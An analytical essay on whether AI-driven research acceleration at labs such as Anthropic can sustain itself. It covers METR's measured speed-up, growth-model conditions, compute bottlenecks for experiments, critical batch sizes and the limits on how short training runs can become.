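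Even at face value, 26% is too small to account for METR's finding. If Claude did 26% of the old work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run only 1.35 times faster. To reach 1.7, people would also need to do the remaining 74% about a quarter faster. This agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw signs that the autonomous contributions will soon grow.

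Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress. It could lead a quarter of all projects, by hours or by number, while people lead the few that produce most of the gains. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

The index rose quickly between February and August. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from that rise that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In February, Kwa had used a simple model to estimate that AI research would be 99% automated in about 2032. That estimate predates the index and METR's assessment, so the date may well be too late. But Todd assumes that the last tasks will be as easy to automate as the first, and companies probably automate the easiest tasks first.

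### The interval between internal models

The dates when models finished training are the closest public evidence of how often Anthropic completes the development loop. According to The Indian Express, the three unreleased models that METR's report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The intervals are therefore roughly one or two months.

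Completion dates show how often a company finishes a model (throughput), while generation time is how long a finished model takes to help produce a new one (latency). Suppose that each model takes six months from the first design decisions to the end of training, and that a new project starts every six weeks. A model then finishes every six weeks, but by that time the company has already designed the next few and may be halfway through training them. The first model that the finished one can help design from the beginning will arrive six months later. A six-week gap between Anthropic's models therefore doesn't show that each one designs its successor in six weeks.

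A finished model can still give some help sooner to projects already under way. We also can't tell from the completion dates whether each of the three models began with its own pre-training. If two of them shared a base and differed only in post-training, the interval between them would be even weaker evidence of how long it takes to build a successor from scratch.

Anthropic has deliberately lengthened one part of the loop. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. He also said the company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check either delay, and that Anthropic decides which research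 counts as safety work.

If Anthropic keeps to the rule, it can't complete more than 26 loops a year through new frontier models, even if everything else takes no time. In practice the other steps take much longer than two weeks, so the rule probably adds only a modest fraction to the present generation time. If those steps shrank to a few days, the two-week wait would make up most of the generation time, and the company would have the strongest commercial reason to drop it.

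### When acceleration sustains itself

A doubled pace shows that AI can speed up its own development, but not that the acceleration will continue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which METR's *Notes* summarise, models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

Jones's equation from the previous section can express what "strong enough" means while people still do part of the research. Let *η* (eta) be the percentage by which total research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%. As before, *λ* measures how much of an increase in effort turns into faster progress, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A 1% rise in capability then makes proportional progress about *λη*% faster through extra effort and about *β*% slower through greater difficulty. The acceleration sustains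 itself if

*λη* > *β*

When AI does all the research and more capability only means more AI researchers, *η* is 1 and the condition is again *λ* > *β*. While people do much of the work, *η* is smaller. If human and AI effort simply add up, *η* is AI's share of the total. With the earlier invented values of 0.7 for *λ* and 0.5 for *β*, AI would have to supply more than 71% of the effort.

Acceleration that fails this test can still be large. More chips, more staff and a growing AI contribution can all raise the pace for years, but each needs a push from outside the feedback loop, and the pace stops rising when that push ends.

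METR's finding is compatible with very different futures. The table below shows three, with progress divided into blocks that would each have taken two years at the old pace. In all three, Anthropic completes the first block in twelve months, as METR says it roughly did. They differ in how the pace changes after that.

| Block of progress (illustrative) | Pace stays at twice the old one | Pace rises by one old pace per block | Pace doubles with each block |
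|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Third | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Fourth | 12 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Fifth | 12 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Total after five | 60 | 34.8 | 23.25 |

If the pace stays constant, every block takes equally long. If the pace rises by the same amount with each block, the blocks keep getting shorter, but their total length still grows without limit. If the pace doubles with each block, infinitely many blocks fit into a finite time, here 24 months. Rodriguez describes this last case when she writes that two years of progress in one year could become two years in six months, then three months, then six weeks.

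In the twelve months after the first block, the first case produces as much progress as two years at the old pace, the second as much as about three and a third years, and the third an unlimited amount. A single comparison of the pace before and after October 2025 can't distinguish them. METR says the acceleration may itself be increasing, which would count against the constant pace. Separating the other two cases would require several more measurements of the pace, each at a higher level of capability.

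### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson use past progress to estimate their *r*, the number of software doublings per doubling of total research effort. They conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, which requires an *r* above 1, though the evidence is also consistent with values below 1.

Past effort is difficult to count, which is the main weakness of this method. Both the number of researchers and their computing power grew each year. If the added computing power produced much of the progress, the same increase in labour alone would achieve less. Past progress is also weak evidence of what will happen as software approaches the best possible efficiency.

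METR's assessment is only indirect evidence about this estimate. METR reports no sign of strong diminishing returns, as one would expect if *r* were near or above 1. It also had access to Anthropic's past efficiency gains and headcounts, which are close to the quantities needed to calculate *r*. But the published index measures what models can do, while *r* describes how efficiently software does it. Without the redacted data, outsiders can't calculate *r* from METR's doubled pace.

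Naam is more sceptical. He argued in September that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. In terms of the condition above, *λη* would have to rise by that factor to equal *β*. If AI supplied 26% of the effort and *λ* were 0.7, the loop would have to be 2.7 times stronger with a *β* of 0.5 and 4.9 times stronger with a *β* of 0.9. These inputs are invented, but they show that a shortfall of the size Naam describes wouldn't be surprising for a company that has automated a quarter of its research.

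Full automation would then close part of the gap. Raising the automated share of the effort from 26% to 100% would strengthen the loop by a factor of 3.8, less than Naam's 5 to 10. To close the rest, AI systems would have to improve research in a way that adding more equally good researchers could not.

METR published its evidence from internal models two months after Naam wrote, and that evidence should make his claim somewhat less convincing. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year and now says he was seriously wrong. METR estimates AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.7, an increase two to five times as large as Greenblatt expected. Still, Naam's main reason for doubt, that each gain in capability speeds up research less than the one before, could be right even if the first few gains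 had enormous effects.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects friction in the research process to prevent a fast takeoff, a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. He bases this more on how AI laboratories work than on a fitted growth curve. Such friction could explain why staff feel 12 times as productive while their company moves only twice as fast.

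The effect of friction depends on how it changes as the work speeds up. If friction always halves the pace of progress, every doubling of capability takes twice as long, but if each doubling would have taken less time than the last, it still does. If friction adds a fixed delay to each loop, such as a week of negotiation over who may use the chips, no loop can be shorter than that delay. If friction grows with speed, as when AI-written code piles up faster than people can review it, it cancels a larger part of each new gain and can prevent self-sustaining acceleration.

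METR's results are evidence against the strongest form of Lambert's view, that friction has already absorbed most of the benefit, because Anthropic doubled its pace despite the friction. The results don't show whether friction will prevent a second or third doubling.

### No visible bottleneck for a year

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in improving algorithms, in computing power for training or experiments, or in data. METR said that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it isn't confident in its assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders don't know which ones looked serious for a time or why METR stopped being concerned about them.

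The finding is about whether progress can continue, which requires less than continued acceleration. A company might have enough computing power to keep its present pace but not enough to quadruple it. METR's conclusion about acceleration is more cautious. It sees a significant risk that further progress will speed up development again, but acknowledges that it may have missed an important bottleneck.

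A year is also a short period for studying this question. At twice the old pace, it covers only two years' worth of earlier progress. If the pace doubled with each block, as in the last column of the table, Anthropic would pass through every level of capability in that same year and meet limits that no one could find in records from 2026.

### Research tasks that only people can do

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) considers research tasks that only humans can do. Such tasks could hold back the whole loop even if they are a small part of the work, because the rest can't go ahead without them.

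Suppose people spend 10% of their research time on tasks that AI systems can't do but every project requires. By Amdahl's law, research can then run at most ten times faster. More efficient software only adds copies of the AI researchers, and the new copies can't do those tasks either. Efficiency alone can therefore bring research close to the tenfold limit but not past it.

Greater capability can raise the limit. If the next model can do half the tasks that previously only people could do, the human share falls from 10% to 5% and the limit rises from 10 to 20. If every later generation halves the share again, the limit keeps doubling. If each generation takes over only a tenth of what remains, the limit rises from 10 to 11.1 and then to 12.3. But if 2% of the work always needs people, research can never run more than 50 times as fast as it once did.

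This is a gap in models that treat AI progress purely as a growing supply of labour. When human and AI effort simply add up, greater efficiency alone can't push *η* above 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. A gain in capability can, if it lets AI systems take over a task that was holding up the rest of the work. But between such gains *η* may be close to zero, because extra AI labour has to wait for people to finish their part. Progress might then come in bursts, speeding up after each newly automated task and slowing before the next.

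Choosing which ideas to pursue is plausibly one task that still depends on people. Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher who told METR that the company had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Here, many quick attempts partly replace good judgement, so greater efficiency can partly substitute for greater capability. This takes little compute only if each attempt does. Ten small changes to a program take almost no compute to try, whereas ten new methods that only show their value in a large training run would need ten large runs.

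People keep other tasks by choice. They approve a training run, judge whether a model is safe enough to use, or wait 14 days before letting it work on its successor. A more capable system could do the same checks faster, but people would still have to allow it to, and those responsible may want more time as the system becomes harder to understand. If they take a week to approve each new model, each loop takes at least a week, however little of the research they still do themselves.

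## Computing power for experiments

An AI that could improve itself without human researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a model's design, data or training method will help, so they train models with and without the change and compare them. Each comparison occupies chips for hours, days or weeks.

Suppose a laboratory's chips can run 100 experiments a day. If the laboratory has 100 researchers, each can test one idea a day. If a million AI researchers shared the same chips, each would get a turn once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. They could spend the wait working out which ideas are most worth testing, which would help somewhat, but the laboratory would still get only 100 results a day.

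AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, so with a fixed stock of chips, each extra copy leaves less computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement from July that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't have been above 1% at the start, and OpenAI didn't say how large it is now.

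### How far thinking can replace computing

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

*F* = [*γK*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1−*γ*)*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*)]^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

*F* is research effort, *K* is the computing power for experiments, and *L* is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight *γ* (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about *σ*% more compute per researcher. At *σ* = 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*).

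When *σ* is below 1, the exponent (*σ*−1)/*σ* is negative, so the term containing *L* shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and research effort approaches a cap of *γ*^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)) × *K*. When *σ* is 1 or more, there is no cap. The table below starts from one unit of each input, gives them equal weight, and holds compute fixed while labour grows.

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | With unlimited labour |
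|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 23.6 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 1,000 | No cap |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | About 250,000 | No cap |

With ten times the labour, the rows differ by little more than a factor of two, so an economist studying a laboratory that grew tenfold would have trouble telling a cap of 32 from no cap.

The caps also depend on *γ*, the weight on compute. At the starting point, *γ* is the percentage by which effort rises when compute rises by 1%, so it is high in a laboratory that is already short of chips. With an elasticity of 0.83, raising *γ* from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the cap from 32 to about 6, and reducing it to 0.3 raises the cap to about 410. People who debate the elasticity often leave *γ* at 0.5 for convenience.

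In Jones's equation, *F* now takes the place of labour. If AI systems do all the research and labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, the condition for singular growth depends on *σ*:

- above 1, it is *λ* > *β*, as before;
- at exactly 1, it is (1−*γ*)*λ* > *β*;
- below 1, it is *β* < 0, which means ideas would have to get easier to find.

The invented values used earlier, 0.7 for *λ* and 0.5 for *β*, meet the first condition. With equal weights they fail the second, because half of 0.7 is 0.35, which is less than 0.5. Whitfill and Wu consider the third condition implausible, because research by a constant number of humans could then explode without AI.

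### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from the data provider PitchBook, training compute from the database of the research organisation Epoch AI, and compute prices from the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using. They took wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial accounts for some years and filled the gaps from job postings and salary websites. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

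Whitfill and Wu assume that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. They can then infer the elasticity from how the mix changed as relative prices changed, without measuring research output.

In the baseline model, *K* is the amount of compute, and the estimate of *σ* is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for noise in the data. At that value, a company that sees the price of compute halve relative to wages buys six times as much compute per researcher, and so spends three times as much on it. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages during these years, and the companies shifted their budgets towards it. If the two inputs had been hard to substitute for each other, compute's share of the budget should have fallen.

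The second model replaces the amount of compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, whose size grows with the company's largest models. This number equals research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. Compute became cheaper, but models grew faster, so the price of one such experiment rose more than wages did. Companies kept paying that price instead of shifting the budget towards staff. The estimate of *σ* in this model is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when the noise is included. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

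So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether a useful experiment has to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. They have better data for the baseline model, but adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate completely, which shouldn't have happened if the baseline model were correct.

The assumption about research compute weakens the second model more. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments a company can run never changes in the data, so the near-zero estimate reflects only how staffing responded to prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. They also treat all researchers as equally good, and they can't fully separate the effect of prices from other changes that came with larger training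 runs.

Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks mostly show the same pattern. With DeepMind alone, where the wage data are best, the estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. With data from 2020 onwards, they are 1.49 and −0.77. But the baseline estimate falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe this as qualitatively similar, which is hard to accept because 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line at 1. With equal weights, it implies a cap of about 325. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could also be slightly above 1.

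A 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure what they achieve, perhaps using AI labour instead of human labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling either alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, the inputs are complements.

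*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, taken from an Epoch AI model of automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. This elasticity describes how research tasks substitute for one another, and Tadepalli leaves the compute needed for experiments out of the model. A software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. Adding a shortage of experiment compute would lower that figure or leave it unchanged.

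### Fewer, smaller and shorter experiments

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, collects the main replies to the objection that limited computing power would prevent such an explosion. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which Davidson converts into a cap of roughly six times today's speed of software progress. He replies that such estimates rely on data in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model first, an option with no equivalent in a factory making washing machines.

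The most obvious way to reduce the computing power needed is to choose experiments better. The estimates from manufacturing describe the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones, and the difference is large in research. Tadepalli points out that the standard growth model implies that enough first-year students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median estimate was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one.

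AI systems are getting better at such choices. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. The comparison doesn't show how many experiments the better decisions saved. A system could choose better than human researchers most of the time and still need nearly as many experiments, because the best available guess about an untried method is often wrong.

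Laboratories can also save compute by stopping experiments early. If a laboratory starts 100 equally large runs, stops 90 of them a tenth of the way through and finishes the other ten, it uses as much compute as 19 full runs, about a fifth of what finishing all 100 would take. This works only if the methods that would perform best in the end are already doing well when the laboratory chooses which runs to stop.

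The largest potential saving in compute comes from using small models. If a run one thousandth the size of the largest gives the same answer, a laboratory can do a thousand of them with the compute that one of the largest would use. Davidson argues that the need for near-frontier experiments can't be as strict as sceptics suppose. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that the supply could support fell considerably. Algorithmic progress didn't slow, as it should have if it depended strictly on those experiments.

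Davidson also mentions a thought experiment in which unlimited AI researchers do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so that labour replaces compute entirely. He doesn't consider it practical. It would also be self-defeating on a fixed stock of chips, because running the researchers would take far more computation than the experiment they replaced.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

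Small experiments are useful only if their results carry over to large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked into this while trying to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed innovations of those years from small models, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together, all those tested reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

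Gundlach and colleagues then compared model families at several sizes, including the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time, and the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better level. By extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023, they estimated that moving from LSTMs to early Transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

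The second innovation whose value grew with scale was a correction to an earlier extrapolation from small models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published rules for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that these rules gave too little to data. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the original tests. Within the range that Kaplan's team tested, the old and corrected rules perform almost equally well, and the corrected rules have a clear advantage only at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the mistake would multiply the computing power needed for a large 2023 run by 3.7.

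On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, which total a factor of about 3,400. A laboratory restricted to small models would have missed most of this benefit, even though it would have found most of the innovations on their list. Small tests can also overstate gains. Multiplying the gains measured for each change separately gives a factor of 21.7, but the changes together produced a factor of only 7.9.

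However, their large-scale figures are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters, and the result is sensitive to the slope of the fitted trend. Researchers have also spent much more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, which may explain part of the gap.

Gundlach and colleagues' results also pose a problem for the sceptics, because they found the Transformer's growing advantage using only small models. A single small run would have missed it, but runs at increasing sizes revealed it. For most of the other changes, the runs showed no such trend. A careful researcher with little compute can therefore learn which ideas deserve a large test, though the Kaplan case shows how easily a fitted trend can be wrong outside the range of the data.

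This seems to weaken Davidson's argument, which relies on evidence from the past decade. Near-frontier experiments became scarcer over that period, but the largest training runs used more and more compute, and old ideas such as the Transformer became more valuable as compute grew. Measured algorithmic progress could therefore stay fast without many new discoveries. With a fixed stock of chips, this source of progress would run out.

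Cunningham and colleagues interpret the same findings differently. Laboratories may have found algorithms that help large runs most because they expected their runs to keep growing. An AI system with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. This seems plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

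### Making each experiment cheaper

Better software reduces the compute needed to run experiments as well as AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match the training performance of GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of 700 since the model's release in 2019. A laboratory whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Davidson considers this a fundamental problem for the sceptics, who assumed that one input stays fixed.

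In the production function, doubling both labour and compute doubles research effort, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. If software efficiency *A* raises both in equal proportion, the condition for singular growth is again *λ* > *β*, even when labour and compute can't replace each other at all.

The two may not improve at the same rate. Suppose that a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI researchers 1% cheaper to run but experiments only *s*% cheaper. With an elasticity below 1, the scarcer input eventually sets the pace, and the condition becomes

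*sλ* > *β*

With 0.7 for *λ* and 0.5 for *β*, *s* has to exceed 0.71 for the acceleration to continue. If the computing power needed for an experiment falls only half as fast as that needed to run an AI researcher, the acceleration dies out. Experiments consist largely of training, while AI researchers are finished models being run, so a technique that makes one more efficient often doesn't help the other.

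Whitfill and Wu point out that an efficiency gain stretches the computing budgets for experiments and for the final training run by the same factor. If experiments have to match the newest models, the laboratory can then run exactly as many as before, because each one has to keep pace with a more capable final model. The laboratory could instead keep experimenting on models as capable as last year's, which need less computing power as efficiency improves, but it would again have to rely on small tests to predict what a larger model will do.

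Cheap experiments don't guarantee progress either. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that hobbyists compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, well before those of human contributors. Experiments on this model cost little, so a shortage of good ideas, rather than of compute, seems to have held the agents back.

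### How laboratories divide their compute now

Experiments already take up most of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used stock-market documents from the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai and an earlier estimate for OpenAI. They compared the estimated cost of training each company's released models with its total spending on R&D compute.

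| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments of all sizes, artificial training data, and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu had to guess how efficiently the chips ran and what they cost per hour, so the shares are rough. The figure for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model whose training compute is very uncertain. The table also shows shares of spending, and the experiments' share of the actual computation is probably somewhat smaller because experiments leave chips idle more often, between runs or after crashes.

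Outsiders can't make this calculation for Anthropic, the company with the best evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI separates Anthropic's spending on research compute from its spending on other compute, but doesn't separate the cost of experiments from the cost of final training runs.

The OpenAI figure is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and Wu's data. They assumed one unit of research compute for every three of training compute, while Denain and Wu estimate that everything outside the final runs cost more than nine times as much as the final runs. Some of the difference probably comes from labeling, since a company may count a large experiment as training. An error in the assumed ratio could bias Whitfill and Wu's estimates unless it was the same every year, which is unlikely for companies that grew from small research groups into large businesses.

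These shares also limit how much compute good judgement alone could save. If OpenAI had known in advance exactly which methods would work, it could have skipped nearly all the exploration and produced the same released models with about a tenth of the research compute. Perfect foresight could have saved more only if it had also led to better methods than the ones OpenAI found. Companies that follow the leaders can skip some exploration by copying what works, so one would expect them to use a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

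### How short the experiment step could become

Davidson's best guess is that the elasticity for AI research lies between 0.83 and 1, which puts the cap at 32 times today's speed or higher. After talking with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, he finds a cap below ten times today's speed implausible. The estimate of returns that he and Eth made for Forethought assumed an elasticity of exactly 1, which he now thinks was probably a little high.

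He concludes that compute is unlikely to stop an intelligence explosion in its early stages but could well do so after software has improved by a few factors of ten. He sees no great difference between the elasticities in his range until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This slightly understates the difference, because in the table of caps, an elasticity of 0.83 already gives only a third as much effort as an elasticity of 1 when labour has grown a thousandfold.

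Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute (the amount of compute multiplied by software efficiency) could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. The simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also hold compute constant. They suggest that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been recently, and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not reach 30 times without a major paradigm shift.

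In the invented cycle of 100 days, research took 55 days, with 30 spent on ideas and code and 25 on experiments. If unlimited AI labour can make research at most twice as fast, it still takes about 27 days, close to the 25 that would remain if ideas and code took no time and nobody improved the experiments. Research would take about nine days if the cap were six, and less than two if it were 32.

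Estimating from the individual savings gives a similar range. Suppose that 23 of the 25 days of experiments go to exploration and two to a large test that checks whether the chosen method still works near full size. If AI researchers need a fifth as many exploratory experiments, make them a tenth of the size on average and stop them halfway through, exploration needs a hundredth of the compute and takes about five and a half hours. The whole step then takes a little over two days, nearly all of it for the large test. Skipping that test would shorten the step to hours, at the risk of repeating Kaplan's mistake in a run that uses most of the company's chips.

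The step might not stay that short, because each further gain takes more experiments as ideas get harder to find. If research has reached its cap and the computing power needed per experiment stops falling, a *β* of 0.5 makes every doubling of software efficiency take 41% longer than the one before. A doubling that needed two days of experiments at the start would need 16 days after six more doublings on the same chips, however many researchers there were.

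## Training runs and how short they can become

Once experiments have settled on a method, the developer has to train the full-size model. Training takes calendar time because it is a sequence of steps, each starting from the result of the one before. In each step, the model makes predictions about a batch of training text, and the training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. The next step needs the adjusted weights, so it can't start early. The length of a run is therefore

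duration = number of steps × time per step

A run of 100,000 steps at one second each takes about 28 hours. A company with a million spare chips can't use them to do the second half while the first half is still going. Extra chips shorten the run only if they allow larger batches, so that it needs fewer steps, or make each step faster.

### How few steps a run can have

Each adjustment to the weights is based on an average over the batch. A larger batch gives a more accurate average, as a larger sample does in an opinion poll, so each step makes more progress. At first, doubling the batch halves the number of steps. Eventually the average is so accurate that more text barely improves it.

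Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, tested a formula for this that Sam McCandlish and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Suppose a model has to reach a given quality. Let *S*min be the fewest steps that could get it there with batches of unlimited size, and *D*min the least data that could get it there with small batches. With a batch of size *B*, the run needs

steps = *S*min × (1 + *B*crit/*B*)

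data = *D*min × (1 + *B*/*B*crit)

The critical batch size, *B*crit, is the minimum amount of data a run can use (*D*min) divided by the minimum number of steps (*S*min). At that size, the run needs twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum data. With batches ten times larger, it needs only 10% more than the minimum steps but 11 times the minimum data. The larger batches therefore cut the number of steps by 45% and multiply the computation by 5.5.

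The formula fitted Bergsma and colleagues' training runs well, except with very small batches. They also found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so the minimum number of steps does too. If model size and data grow in proportion, 10,000 times as much computation means 100 times as much data but only ten times as many steps.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, got similar results from a formula that adds up separate errors for model size, batch size and number of steps. The error from having too few steps doesn't depend on the batch size, so a larger batch can't remove it. The formula is less reliable far outside the data it was fitted to. When fitted to one of two collections of training runs, it implies that a large enough model with enough training could predict text perfectly, which Schaipp acknowledges can't be right.

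Some runs could still take far fewer steps with almost no change in the loss, the measure of prediction error. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes a small model trained on 10.4 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Raising the batch size from 256,000 tokens to 2 million cut the number of steps from about 40,000 to 5,000 and changed the loss by no more than 0.004. The usable batch size also changes during a run. According to *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), it is close to zero at the start, rises quickly and then levels off. Starting with small batches and enlarging them trained OLMo 1B, an open language model, to a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer steps. Each such saving brings a run closer to *S*min, the minimum number of steps, so a developer can't keep repeating it.

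### How fast a step can be

Chips that share a training step have to exchange results. They can lose time because the links carry too little data per second (bandwidth) or because even the smallest message or calculation takes some minimum time (latency). Adding chips and links increases bandwidth but doesn't reduce latency.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how latency limits the training speed of a simplified language model. Each layer needs two large matrix multiplications in sequence when the model makes its predictions, and two more when the program traces the errors back. If *L* is the number of layers and *t* the latency of one multiplication, a step takes at least 4*Lt*, however many chips share it. They put *t* at about nine microseconds, including communication between chips. A model with 100 layers then needs at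 least 3.6 milliseconds per step, so the run of 100,000 steps could shrink from 28 hours to six minutes at best. They thought technology like today's could cut latency about tenfold at most.

One analysis estimated how large a training run could be if it had to finish within three months. The largest run at the time used around 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, chips would increasingly sit idle waiting for data. Beyond about 2 × 10^31, latency would prevent the run from finishing in time, however many chips it used. At 2024 growth rates, companies would have reached the lower limit in about three years.

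Both limits fall quickly as runs get shorter. Halving the time halves the number of steps and so the amount of data, which suits a model half as large, so the computation falls to a quarter. For a run of one day, the same formulas put the limits at roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP for efficient training and 2 × 10^27 for any training at all. The largest run of 2024, if done in one day, would have been at about 40 times the efficient limit but well under the latency limit.

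That analysis is two years old, and newer measurements have changed its most important assumption. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of the computation. They also tried the cube root as an optimistic alternative, which raised the efficient three-month limit to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. If the critical batch size grows as the square root of the data, as Bergsma and colleagues found, it grows as the fourth root of the computation, which is between the two. The limits are therefore probably looser than the 2024 baseline, although the new measurements come from models far smaller than frontier models.

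For three-month runs, money may matter more than either limit, because 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 prices. Data movement is a bigger problem for a company that wants to finish an affordable run in a day.

Such a company might also choose a different model size. Bergsma and colleagues found that small models trained on unusually large amounts of data can reach a given quality sooner than models with the usual ratio of data to size, because their steps are quicker and more data allows larger batches. This assumes that the time per step depends on how much computation the step requires. If the chips could do all of a step's computation at once, only the number of steps would matter, and a large model trained for few steps would finish first, though it would use more computation. Real models fall between these two cases because their layers have to run in order.

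### Spending better algorithms on speed or on capability

If better algorithms make training 16 times more efficient, a developer whose runs take 100 days could keep them that long and train a much more capable model. It could instead use the same chips to match its last model in just over six days, or compromise on a 25-day run with the equivalent of four times the old computation. Shorter runs add no capability by themselves, but a developer who uses every gain for capability still waits 100 days for each new model.

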